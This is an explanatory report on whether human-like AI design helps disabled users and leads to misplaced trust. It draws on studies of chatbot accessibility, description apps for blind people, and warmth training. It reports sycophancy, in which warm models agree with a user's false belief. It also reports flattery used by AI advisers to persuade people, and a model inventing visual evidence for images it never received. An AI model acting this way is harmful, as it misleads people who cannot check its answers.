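# Human-like AI design: access for disabled people and speakers of under-served languages, and the risk of misplaced trust

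## What is human-like design, and what has it to do with accessibility?

Human-like design means giving a machine features that people associate with other people, such as a natural voice, a name, the word "I", small talk, and expressed feeling. Makers of chatbots and voice assistants mostly do this to make their products easier and more pleasant to use. People who cannot see a screen, type, or read the dominant language of the country they live in may be able to use a spoken conversation when they could not use a printed page or a menu of icons. But the same features may also lead people to trust a machine's answers more than they should.

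Late in 2024, a legally blind man of 53 photographed some cheese and asked an app on his phone whether there was any blue mould on it. The app answered that no blue mould was visible, but a friend nearby looked and saw some. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports the exchange from a two-week diary study of a visual description tool, an app that turns a photo or live video into words and, in recent versions, answers follow-up questions. The app described most photographs correctly but made errors far more often on follow-up questions like this one. Its wrong answer was a plain, complete sentence, as a right one would have been, so if the man had been alone, nothing in the wording would have given him reason to doubt it.

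### Design and perception

Anthropomorphism is a user's attribution of human qualities to a machine, whether or not the designer intended it. Robotics researchers call the design of human-like features "anthropomimesis". *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) assigns responsibility for anthropomorphism to the perceiver and for anthropomimesis to the developer. More human-like design usually produces more anthropomorphism, but either can occur without the other. People anthropomorphise machines that nobody built to resemble a person, and too many human-like features on an obviously non-human system can seem fake to them.

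Language makes this perception hard for designers to control. *AI Automatons* (2025) points out that until recently only people produced fluent language, so a system that produces it readily seems human-like, even if its makers didn't intend that. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Freire, Nahon and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They doubt that people can avoid it just by knowing they are talking to a computer.

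The worry began with ELIZA, a simple chatbot that the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. According to an account quoted by Berry and Ciston (2024), his secretary knew ELIZA was a program but still asked him to leave the room after typing a few sentences to it. The "ELIZA effect" is now the usual name for reading more understanding into a computer's words than the program warrants.

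*Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) treats design and perception together, using "anthropomorphism" to cover both the designer's cues and the user's projections. This has some merit, since neither explains much alone, but it obscures who can change what. A company can remove a name or a voice from its product, but it can only guess what a particular user will then perceive.

### Four kinds of cue

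A cue is a single human-like feature that a designer can add, remove or adjust. There are a great many of them. DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, went through 395 real outputs and found 19 types in text alone. For questions of access a coarser sorting will do:

- Conversation and turn-taking. The system accepts a question in ordinary words and keeps track of what came before, so a user can follow up with "and the expiry date?" without starting again.
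- Voice or appearance. A synthetic voice reads out an answer, or a signing avatar (a computer-generated figure that produces sign language) signs it.
- Warmth and expressed feeling. Replika is a companion chatbot, one designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. One of its outputs in DeVrio and colleagues' collection reads "YES! I'm excited for you!"
- Claims to be or feel like a person. The same collection has Google's LaMDA producing "I think I am human at my core", and Google's Gemini affirming that it has conscious experiences when it eats pizza.

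It isn't always clear what counts as human-like. The word "I" may be just a convenience of conversation, or it may suggest a self. Phrases like "maybe" and "I don't know" make a system seem more human because they suggest a mind aware of its own limits, but DeVrio and colleagues note that they may also help people avoid relying on wrong answers. Removing every human-like expression would therefore remove some useful warnings.

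Xiao and colleagues sort cues differently, into perceptual, linguistic, behavioural and cognitive groups. Their scheme suits a designer deciding what to build, but it is less useful here because the linguistic group combines pronouns, politeness and emotional expression, which differ a lot in whether anyone needs them to access information.

Access depends most clearly on the first two kinds. In the diary study, participants asked the app something after its initial description in 375 of 551 entries. *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) cites earlier research in which blind and low-vision users preferred a back-and-forth exchange, where they could question an answer, to a single fixed explanation. For a person who can neither see a screen nor use a keyboard, speaking and listening may be the only way to use an AI system.

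Even so, people who need a voice don't necessarily need one that sounds human. Blind participants in *Designing Conversational Multimodal 3D Printed Models with People who are Blind* (2023) disagreed about how human a voice should sound. Two with mild hearing loss found human-sounding voices easier to understand than heavily synthetic ones. Another preferred the natural voices for their intonation but might still have chosen a screen reader's robotic voice because it was familiar. Another suggestion was that a faster, more robotic voice would work better in a quiet room. Listeners in general also distinguish between how human a voice sounds and how much they would like to talk to it. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) played people pairs of voices speaking the same line. Listeners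 picked a synthetic voice over an actor's 19% of the time when asked which sounded more human, and 36% of the time when asked which they would rather talk to.

The case for warmth is less obvious, though a patient tone might keep someone in a conversation they would otherwise abandon. Claims to personhood seem even harder to defend as access, because a chatbot can read someone a label without claiming human experiences such as eating. Some of the benefit even comes from the machine not being a person. Dey and colleagues interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people, who valued asking fewer favours of family and friends and having more privacy around matters they would rather not reveal to anyone they knew.

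If designers kept only the first two kinds of cue, the tool might stay useful, but some people would probably still mistake it for a person. Users judge human-likeness largely by conversation flow, response speed and perspective-taking, according to *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), so some of what makes a system accessible also makes it seem human.

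### Accessibility, and the chat window that shuts people out

Accessibility is the property of a product or service that lets people with disabilities perceive, understand and operate it. For websites, *Introduction to Web Accessibility*, by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, adds that people should also be able to contribute. It covers auditory, cognitive, neurological, physical, speech and visual disabilities. People may also bring their own assistive technology, which the World Health Organization's *Assistive technology* (2024) defines as products that maintain or improve a person's functioning, together with the related systems and services. Examples include wheelchairs, hearing aids, captioning and speech recognition. Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) is another example, and includes tools such as speech-generating devices for people who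 cannot rely on their own speech. More than 2.5 billion people need at least one assistive product. In some low-income countries, as few as 3% of the people who need such products have them, compared with 90% in some high-income countries.

An under-served language is a language or dialect for which AI systems have little training data, or in which they work markedly worse than in standard English. Speaking such a language is not a disability, but its speakers, like some disabled people, may be unable to use an existing service.

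A chatbot can serve as assistive technology and still be inaccessible. Many blind people use a screen reader, software that reads aloud what is on a page. It doesn't announce a chatbot's reply unless the developer has coded an announcement, so the user must search the transcript after every message to find out whether a reply has arrived. *Third-Party Chatbots and Accessibility* (Deacon, 2026) lists this among the four most common failures found in accessibility audits of chat widgets. Another is that keyboard focus enters the chat window and cannot leave. A third is unlabelled icon buttons, which a screen reader reads only as "button". Deacon ranks the fourth, a launch button that works with a mouse but not a keyboard, as the most severe because it prevents keyboard users from opening the chat at all.

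One of Dey and colleagues' interviewees could hear an answer through the screen reader JAWS but could not find it again to copy it. The researchers conclude that an inaccessible interface produces "no conversation at all", however good the model is.

The repairs are well understood. *Touching or Chatting* (2026) describes a study website whose developers worked with a blind co-author. They added hidden page regions that announce "AI is thinking" and then read out the reply, headings that let users jump between messages, and spoken labels, "You said" and "Assistant said", before each turn. The labels tell users who is speaking, which sighted users commonly learn from the position and colour of speech bubbles.

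Such repairs can be hard to keep in place. *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (2026) sorted users' complaints into three clusters, the largest of which, with 262 reports, concerned screen readers and other assistive technology. Blind and low-vision software professionals in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) found that frequent updates kept breaking accessibility, although Dey and colleagues' interviewees felt that accessibility had improved considerably over time. Bailey (2026), in *Making Immersive LLM Chat Experiences More Accessible*, lists reduced employability among the effects of exclusion from chat interfaces, which makes the stakes high for people who write software for a living.

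### Trust and reliance

Once a user can get an answer from the system, whether they believe it and whether they act on it are separate questions. Trust is an attitude, a broad impression of the system. Reliance is behaviour, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats it as something to measure case by case, by whether a person accepts or rejects a given piece of advice. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option", one explained. A blind person alone with an unlabelled tin is in a similar position, so heavy use of a tool is weak evidence that its users trust it.

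Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with how reliable the system is on each kind of task. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) takes the term from Lee and See. Misplaced trust is greater than the system's reliability or purposes warrant for the task at hand. Too little trust is also a failure, because a person who ignores a tool that reads letters well loses the access it offers.

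An invented example shows why trust needs to match a tool's reliability on each kind of task. Suppose a reading tool is right 95% of the time on flat printed pages and 60% of the time on curved medicine bottles, and its owner trusts it equally for both. Over 80 page readings and 20 bottle readings, it makes four mistakes on the pages and eight on the bottles, so it is right 88% of the time overall. An owner who expects 88% accuracy on everything has the average right, but is a little too wary of the page readings and much too confident in the bottle readings. Mistakes on the bottles also matter more because they hold medicine, so a calibrated owner would act on the page readings but get a second opinion on the bottles. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) makes the general point that people need to recognise high- and low-reliability situations and adapt to them, which raising or lowering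 their average level of trust doesn't achieve.

Real gaps can be wider. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite a test of two older reading tools, Seeing AI and OrCam, which correctly identified every word on printed material such as magazines but only 13% of words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. A blind user can feel that a bottle is curved, but blur and poor light, which also cause trouble, are harder to detect by touch. One of Dey and colleagues' interviewees caught a wrong measurement, but only because they already knew the subject, and people often use these tools when they have no other way to check.

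The word "purposes" in the definition covers a different case. A companion chatbot might never state a falsehood and still receive more trust than it should, because what feels like confiding in a responsive partner may in practice be, as Freire and colleagues put it, disclosure to the corporation that runs it. ("Disclosure" also has a second sense in this field, and the more common one in law: telling a person that they are dealing with an AI system or with AI-generated content.)

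### Why fluency is a poor sign of accuracy

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and the app that missed the mould, produces text a fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, given the text so far and a numerical encoding of any photograph supplied. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training on huge quantities of human writing makes the fragments fit together into good sentences. Clear evidence in the photograph shifts the probabilities towards the right answer, but the model can still produce text when the evidence is weak, and a smudged label can yield "200 mg" as easily as "100 mg". A fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the input is called a hallucination.

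The model could instead produce "I can't read this", which is also just a string of words. Declining to answer for lack of evidence is called abstention, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing discourage it. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" always earns zero. Human raters may add to the problem because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025), and developers use such ratings to decide which outputs to reward in training.

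Listeners can judge something of how sure a person is from how fluently they speak. A relative squinting at a smudged label slows down, says "I think", and will look again if asked. Listeners judge machines the same way, and this misleads them. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues warn that users may take an answer's length, specificity and human-like style as signs that it is trustworthy. Their own app, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, sometimes declined to read text aloud, mostly when the model classed the content as sensitive. When the text was unreadable, it gave a confident-sounding answer anyway. Users could therefore learn something about the developer's rules on private information from the refusals, but very little about whether the print was legible.

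## Does a more human-like AI make people trust it more?

The usual worry about human-like design is that human-like cues make people see a machine as more like a person, and so trust it more than they should. Experiments support fairly well the idea that these cues change how people see the machine, but the effect on trust seems to depend on the cue and the kind of trust. In the largest experiment so far, people on average trusted a friendlier, more human-seeming text chatbot no more than a plain one. But adding a voice made people rate answers as more accurate, and in another experiment people agreed more often with a warm chatbot's wrong answers. Training a model to be warm can also make it wrong more often, which is a problem even if people's trust doesn't change.

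### What counts as trusting a machine

Some researchers ask people how much they trust a system, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. Others measure behaviour, such as how much money people hand over or whether they accept advice. Behaviour doesn't always follow a general attitude of trust. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave an algorithm's numerical predictions more weight than a person's, and others in which they abandoned an algorithm after seeing it fail, even though it still outperformed the human alternative.

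People's trust ratings can rise while their behaviour stays the same, or the other way round. Someone might give a pleasant chatbot four out of five for trust and still check everything it produces.

### The largest experiment

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, by Robin Schimmelpfennig and three colleagues, reports two studies with 3,500 people in ten countries. In the first, 1,100 people chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes, in their own language, about everyday matters such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated it somewhat or completely human-like. When asked about consciousness in a questionnaire, 75% rated the chatbot as conscious, but fewer than 1 in 200 mentioned consciousness when explaining in their own words what had or hadn't seemed human. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, so this study can't show the effects of design.

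For the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 2,400 people in six of those countries to one of four versions of the chatbot. They varied two things:

- Design characteristics. The human-like setting had a name (Alex, or a local equivalent), a human emoji as its picture, colloquial language, and reply times and lengths that varied. The machine-like setting had a robot emoji and a steady, neutral delivery.
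- Conversational sociability. The high setting was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The low setting kept to facts and the task.

Combining the two features gives four versions of the chatbot, one with neither feature, one with both, and two with only one. People rated the version with both as more human-like than the version with neither, by 0.386 points on a five-point scale. Either feature alone produced about half that increase. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and intelligence didn't change significantly.

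The researchers measured trust as behaviour, using a trust game. Each person started with 100 points, convertible into a cash bonus, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot could then send points back. Someone who sent 60 points kept 40, and the chatbot received 180. If it returned half, the person finished with 130, and if it returned nothing, they finished with 40. Sending nothing guaranteed 100. People who sent more points were therefore risking more on the chatbot returning enough.

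People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like versions. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations (the statistic d, which expresses a difference relative to how much individuals vary). A study can find no difference because it is too small to detect one, so the researchers added an equivalence test, which ruled out a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation or more in either direction. By a rough calculation from the group sizes, the true average effect is probably within about an eighth of a standard deviation of zero. Self-reported trust didn't rise significantly in the pooled sample either, but people engaged more with the most human-like version, sending it more messages (d = 0.25).

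This is good evidence against the simple worry that people trust a more human-like AI more, but the trust game is an odd way to study misplaced trust in a chatbot's answers. The researchers told participants that the AI wanted to maximise its own points, so anyone who took that literally had a good reason to send nothing, however pleasant the chat had been. The game also measures whether people expect a chatbot to be generous, while someone asking about a medicine bottle needs to know whether the answer is correct. The questionnaire came closer by asking whether the chatbot's information was correct, but participants had only made small talk with it for a few minutes, so there was little for it to get wrong.

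The study was also limited to text, one short session and one model, GPT-4o, and it reports no separate results for disabled people. GPT-4o is sociable by default, so even the plainest of the four chatbot versions may have seemed fairly human. Three of the four researchers work for Google, and Schimmelpfennig did the work while at Google Research, though the researchers state that the company had no role in the study's design or analysis. They meant to register their analysis plan in advance, but an upload problem prevented it.

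The average may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design raised self-reported trust, willingness to use the chatbot again and the tendency to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with human-like presentation but no added sociability lowered all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice inauthenticity because they are more familiar with human-like machines. But it's probably too early to explain the pattern, and the researchers call the country results exploratory. Each version had only about 100 people per country, so the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. There were also 108 tests (six outcomes, six countries and three comparisons with the plain version), and about five would be significant by chance if design had no effect anywhere.

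### Adding a voice, or the word "I"

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn and colleagues, 2024), an older experiment, tested a cue that the trust-game study left out. In it, 2,165 US adults each clicked through 20 prepared questions about health, careers, medication, travel and cooking, and a simulated chatbot gave scripted answers. Some people only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice speak them. The answers opened with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found" and were otherwise identical.

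The voice made the system seem more human-like, and people who heard it rated the answers as more accurate overall, although the words were the same. The effect was more favourable to the voice on health questions than on medication or career questions. But the voice did not change how trustworthy people judged the system to be at the end, how risky they thought it would be to rely on a wrong answer, or whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere.

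The word "I" had much less effect. It didn't change how human-like the system seemed, and it had no overall effect on perceived accuracy. It made answers to medication questions seem more accurate and less risky, but did the opposite for career questions. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" makes medication answers sound like they come from an expert and career answers sound like someone's opinion. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. People may also have stopped noticing an opening phrase that they read 20 times.

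The result for the voice matters more for access, because many people who can't read a screen need speech. But the evidence is limited, because participants rated a scripted demonstration and only said whether they would check an answer, which is different from checking it. The study also didn't compare reactions to right and wrong answers, so we can't tell whether the extra belief was misplaced.

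### People who see a chatbot as human-like tend to trust it

In that experiment, participants who saw the system as more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy, and the association was strong. But neither the voice nor the pronoun changed the average trustworthiness rating. This helps to explain why the worry is so widespread, because researchers who only ran a survey would have found the association and could easily have attributed the trust to the design.

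The same split appears in a study of financial advice. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people, mostly Americans, ask a simulated adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had either a human photo or a picture of a computer, was called either "David" or a bot code, and wrote in either a friendly or a machine-like style. The friendly style raised perceived human-likeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photo had a smaller, borderline effect, and the name had almost none. None of the cues significantly changed trust in the adviser's competence or in its warmth and goodwill.

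Perceived human-likeness, however, correlated with both kinds of trust (0.39 for competence and 0.59 for goodwill, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The design accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in how human-like people found the adviser. Most of the rest presumably came from differences between the people. Someone who likes chatbots may rate one highly on every question. Someone who finds the advice convincing may also come to see the adviser as more of a person, so trust could cause the perception as well as result from it.

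In the study by Reani and colleagues, people who saw the adviser as human-like tended to think it competent, and people who thought it competent tended to see less risk in its recommendation. But perceived human-likeness was also directly associated with slightly higher perceived risk, mainly among people who said they knew a lot about finance. Reani and colleagues conclude that anthropomorphism indirectly reduces perceived risk by increasing trust, but their data don't establish this. Perceived human-likeness was not randomly assigned, so other differences between people could account for any of these links.

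This experiment was too small to show that the cues do nothing. The most human-like version scored 0.57 points higher on perceived human-likeness than the most machine-like one. If the correlation between perceived human-likeness and trust in the adviser's goodwill were entirely causal, that difference would raise trust in goodwill by about 0.24 points. With roughly 157 people per version, a comparison of the two would detect an effect that small a little less than half the time. The trust-game experiment had about 600 people per version, so its null result is more informative.

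Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas and his team surveyed 277 voice assistant users, according to KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026). The survey found only correlations. Users who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to give it up. Human-likeness was not directly linked to lower perceived risk. Chen's explanation is that people judge technology they can't inspect by how they feel about the device.

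The team analysed the survey with structural equation modelling, in which researchers propose how variables affect one another and test how well that model fits the observed correlations. A good fit doesn't establish which variable affects which. People who worry less about security may find it easier to enjoy a talking speaker, which could produce much the same survey responses. Perceived security risk also differs from belief in the speaker's answers, and bears more on what people are willing to say near the device.

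Two smaller studies have similar problems. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) surveyed 173 people and found that daily users of both ChatGPT and Google rated ChatGPT as more human-like and more trustworthy than people who used only Google daily. They were also more willing to prefer ChatGPT for its human-likeness even if it gave incorrect or misleading information. But people who dislike a tool tend not to use it every day, so these differences may largely reflect who chooses to use ChatGPT daily. *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) let 60 people adjust a chatbot's personality with sliders, and participants reported more human-likeness and more trust. The sliders also gave them control over the chatbot, which could raise trust by itself.

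### Agreeing with a warm chatbot when it is wrong

A better test of misplaced trust is to have the chatbot give wrong answers on purpose and see whether people accept them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, did this with 199 people and six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first showed that they could recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the wrong answer was Asian elephants. Half the participants used a warm chatbot and half used a neutral one, and each chatbot gave three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could look things up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

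Participants agreed with wrong answers more when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral. Yazan and colleagues think warmth had this effect when people were uncertain. Warmth didn't stop people from checking answers. Whether they checked depended mainly on characteristics they had before the study, including how much they already trusted chatbots, and some checked regardless while others never did. The stakes were low, at ten pence a question, and each person saw only three wrong answers, so a larger study is needed to measure the size of the effect. But this is the most direct evidence that a human-like cue can increase reliance on wrong answers specifically.

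*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) found a similar pattern when it tested several chatbot personas with ASHAs, India's community health workers. On the clearer cases, the workers followed 84.7% of the chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones, so they could only partly tell the two apart. When the chatbot had a friend-like persona, the workers said it confirmed what they already thought, which encouraged them to accept its answers quickly.

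Conversation may be persuasive even without added friendliness. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an adviser and then answered again. The researchers told the AI advisers which answer to argue for. Discussion changed people's answers much more than a static hint that only named an option. Flattery was the tactic most associated with success.

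People may have been responding to something other than human-likeness. Participants followed the AI advisers 83% of the time and the human advisers 65% of the time. If seeming human were the main source of trust, the human advisers should have done better, though they were ordinary participants and may well have been worse at arguing. Conversation also lets an adviser give reasons and answer objections, which would help any persuader, human or AI.

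The most important finding for access in these experiments is that people could tell accurate AI advisers from inaccurate ones only when they got feedback. When they learned the correct answer after each discussion, they followed consistently accurate advisers 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed accurate advisers 38% of the time and wrong ones 48% of the time. Jones and colleagues also found that reliance tended to start high and fall only after people saw evidence of error. People who use AI because they can't check something themselves often won't get that evidence.

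### Warmth can change the answers themselves

Human-like cues can also cause misplaced trust by changing the model rather than the user. If a company makes its chatbot warmer and the chatbot becomes less accurate as a result, a user who previously trusted it the right amount now trusts it too much, even though their level of trust hasn't changed.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite about 3,700 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, and told it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on the rewritten replies and compared it with the original.

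The original models got between 4% and 35% of questions wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions' error rates were higher by the following amounts:

| Test | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 8.6 |
| Questions that invite common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General trivia | 4.9 |

The error rate rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points after adjusting for task and model. A user who accepted every answer would therefore act on about seven more wrong answers in every hundred. The range given in the paper's abstract, 10 to 30 points, is well above the average for plain questions.

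The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example from the paper, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model echoes a user's opinion even though it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn this from human writing, in which warm language often goes with avoiding contradiction.

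To test whether any extra training would have damaged the models, the researchers retrained three of the larger ones on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer running only those tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had weaker and less consistent effects.

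Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, disputed the explanation. They built a larger training set from the same source of conversations and also trained models on the replies with their tone unchanged, a comparison the original study lacked. Those models often lost as much accuracy as the warm ones. On the test of common falsehoods, for example, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74% correct to 65% with either kind of training. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to distribution shift, a mismatch between a model's training material (here, long chats) and the tasks it is then given (here, mostly single factual questions).

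This criticism is serious for small models, but it doesn't refute the original result. Shi and colleagues trained only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and used about ten times as many conversations as the original study. The cold-style comparison used three larger models, and the training alone did little damage to them. Small models may be easier to damage. In the original study, too, only the smallest model lost much general knowledge.

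In Shi and colleagues' own results, warmth also appears to account for some of the lost accuracy. When they trained on material that matched the tasks, most of the accuracy losses shrank or disappeared. But on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts its own earlier answers, the uniformly warm versions of all three models scored below both their originals and versions whose tone varied with the subject. Llama fell from 50% to 27% with uniform warmth and to 42% with varied tone. The researchers accept that uniform warmth does more harm than varied tone on some tasks. Warmth probably makes models less accurate when being right means disagreeing with someone, and careless training probably causes further losses that have little to do with tone.

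How far this applies to a given product is uncertain. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave agreeable and disagreeable personas to 13 downloadable models and found that agreeableness raised sycophancy a lot in some, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and much less in others. Newer and larger models are still sycophantic in some form. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found them often sycophantic and rarely cold. Telling the models to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but seven then failed more often to acknowledge users' feelings or views when they should have.

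### Why these results are compatible

Misplaced trust depends on which answers people accept, so a general measure of trust may barely change when misplaced trust rises. Suppose a tool gives 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones. A user accepts 15 of the right answers whether the tool's style is neutral or warm, but accepts 1 wrong answer with the neutral style and 2 with the warm one. Overall acceptance rises only from 80% to 85%, which a questionnaire or a trust game might well miss, but the user acts on twice as many mistakes. Schimmelpfennig's null result and the finding of more agreement with a warm chatbot's wrong answers could therefore both be correct.

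The cues also differ a good deal in strength. In the financial experiment, giving the adviser a name had almost no effect, even on how human it seemed. A friendly writing style made chatbots seem more human without measurably raising general trust. Speech raised perceived accuracy, but only in one experiment and only in people's ratings. So removing a chatbot's name or portrait probably wouldn't prevent many mistakes. Warmth is a bigger concern because it may affect both how often the model is wrong and how readily people agree with it when it is.

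The surveys are also consistent with this if they mostly reflect differences between people. Some users see almost any chatbot as human-like and trust it, and they would probably do the same with a plainer one.

The evidence is thinnest for speech, the cue that matters most to people who can't read a screen. Cohn and colleagues accepted only participants with normal or corrected vision, so everyone who heard an answer could also read it.

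## How well do conversational description tools serve blind people?

Conversational description tools usually give blind people an accurate general account of a photograph. They are much less reliable when asked about details, especially printed text. In the most detailed field study so far, more than one in five follow-up questions got an answer containing something false. Blind users can't check these answers by looking, so they may never discover some of the errors. No study seems to have established how much of the resulting misplaced trust comes from the tools' human-like style and how much from the difficulty of checking.

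### From volunteers and captions to conversation

For a long time, a blind person who wanted to know what a label said had to find someone to read it. VizWiz, a research system from 2010, let people use a phone to send sighted volunteers a photo and a question. The answer could take a while, and each exchange allowed only one photo and one question. Be My Eyes and Aira replaced the photo with a live video call, so the helper could ask the caller to turn a tin round. But a helper isn't always available, and a stranger sees whatever the camera is pointing at.

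Apps such as Seeing AI then captioned users' photos without a stranger's help. But the caption was fixed, so someone who heard "a can on a table" couldn't ask what was in the can. The captions were also often poor. In an earlier diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, captions from an app built on Microsoft's models matched how a person would describe the scene in only 32% of 316 entries.

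Current tools use multimodal models, which accept images and text together. After the first description, the user can ask a follow-up question, such as "How many grams of sugar per serving does this have?" The app sends the model the photo again, along with the conversation so far and the new question. The user can decide which details matter, as they could with a sighted helper, without having to ask anyone a favour.

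### Two weeks with a description tool

For their newer study, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues built an app called VisionPal, because commercial apps don't let researchers collect usage data. It worked much like Seeing AI, with a one-sentence description followed by a chat. Thirteen blind people and seven with low vision, aged 19 to 75, used it for two weeks in late 2024. They produced 551 diary entries, each with a photo, a description, any conversation that followed and usually a short survey. The researchers then checked the descriptions and answers against the photos.

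People used the app for many things. A man moving house photographed his boxes and asked where a particular one was. A potter asked how his sculptures would look to a sighted person. A Paralympic athlete on a treadmill checked that her guide dog was still nearby. Eight people used it to find out what was on a computer screen when their screen reader failed.

The initial descriptions were very accurate. The researchers gave a description 3 points if it contained nothing false, 2 if it contained one false detail and 1 if it contained more. The average was 2.9, and 92% of descriptions got a 3. In the team's earlier study, the average was 1.96 out of 3. The improvement is probably real, but the scores aren't quite comparable because the top score in the earlier study meant matching a human description. The newer scoring counted only false details, so a brief description could leave a lot out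 and still get a 3.

The follow-up answers were worse. Participants asked 626 questions, of which the researchers judged 549 answerable from the photo:

| What happened | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 311 | 56.6% |
| Incomplete answer, but nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Answer with some true and some false information | 43 | 7.8% |
| Wholly false answer | 79 | 14.4% |
| App declined to answer | 59 | 10.8% |
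| App ignored the question or failed technically | 22 | 4.0% |

The two rows with false information add up to 22.2% of the questions. Among the 468 questions the app answered, the share is 26%. These figures leave out the 77 questions that couldn't be answered from the photo, for instance because it was too blurred, and false answers may be more likely for those questions.

Users asked about text and graphics most often, and the app made the most errors on those questions. Of 156 such questions, it gave an answer containing something false to 54 (34.6%) and refused to answer 28. It gave only 118 actual answers, so nearly half of them were at least partly false. The mistakes tended to be small and plausible, such as a wrong address, cooking time or medicine dose. The app did much better on visual features, such as the colour of a shirt, answering 77% of those questions correctly.

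Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from the preference for confident answers among human raters mentioned earlier. That may well be part of it, but answering follow-up questions is also harder than describing a photo. A model writing a one-sentence description can mention the large red box and leave out the small print. When a user asks for the cooking time, the model has to find that detail, even if it is the hardest thing in the picture to read.

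Participants rated their trust at 3.76 out of 5 on average and their satisfaction at 4.13. They were rating everything the app had told them in an entry, including the description, so a fairly high score isn't necessarily a mistake. Only 26 of the 446 completed entries got one of the two lowest trust ratings, typically because the person had discovered that an answer was wrong by acting on it or asking a sighted person. A false answer could leave trust intact if nobody checked it. One participant gradually stopped cross-checking because the app had been right so often, which is reasonable for general descriptions but risky for text.

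All the participants had used such tools before, and beginners might be more trusting. The researchers had also told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the study can't show how much harm the errors would do in ordinary use.

### Newer models

VisionPal ran on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is far behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but there doesn't seem to be a comparable field study of blind people using one, so it's hard to say how many fewer.

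The available benchmarks don't measure how well these tools serve blind people. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on the 522 visual reasoning tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026). One task is to judge whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director, which is very different from reading a soup tin.

In a more relevant check, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026, the same benchmark tasks with the images removed. Its score fell to 6.6%, but it still answered questions about pictures it hadn't received. When asked what had created a muddy channel and what visible evidence supported this, it answered that a flash flood had, and listed exposed roots and broken logs as evidence. The tasks had expected answers to match, which may encourage guessing, and an app might instruct the model differently. Still, the check shows that the model can make up visual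 evidence when it has no image.

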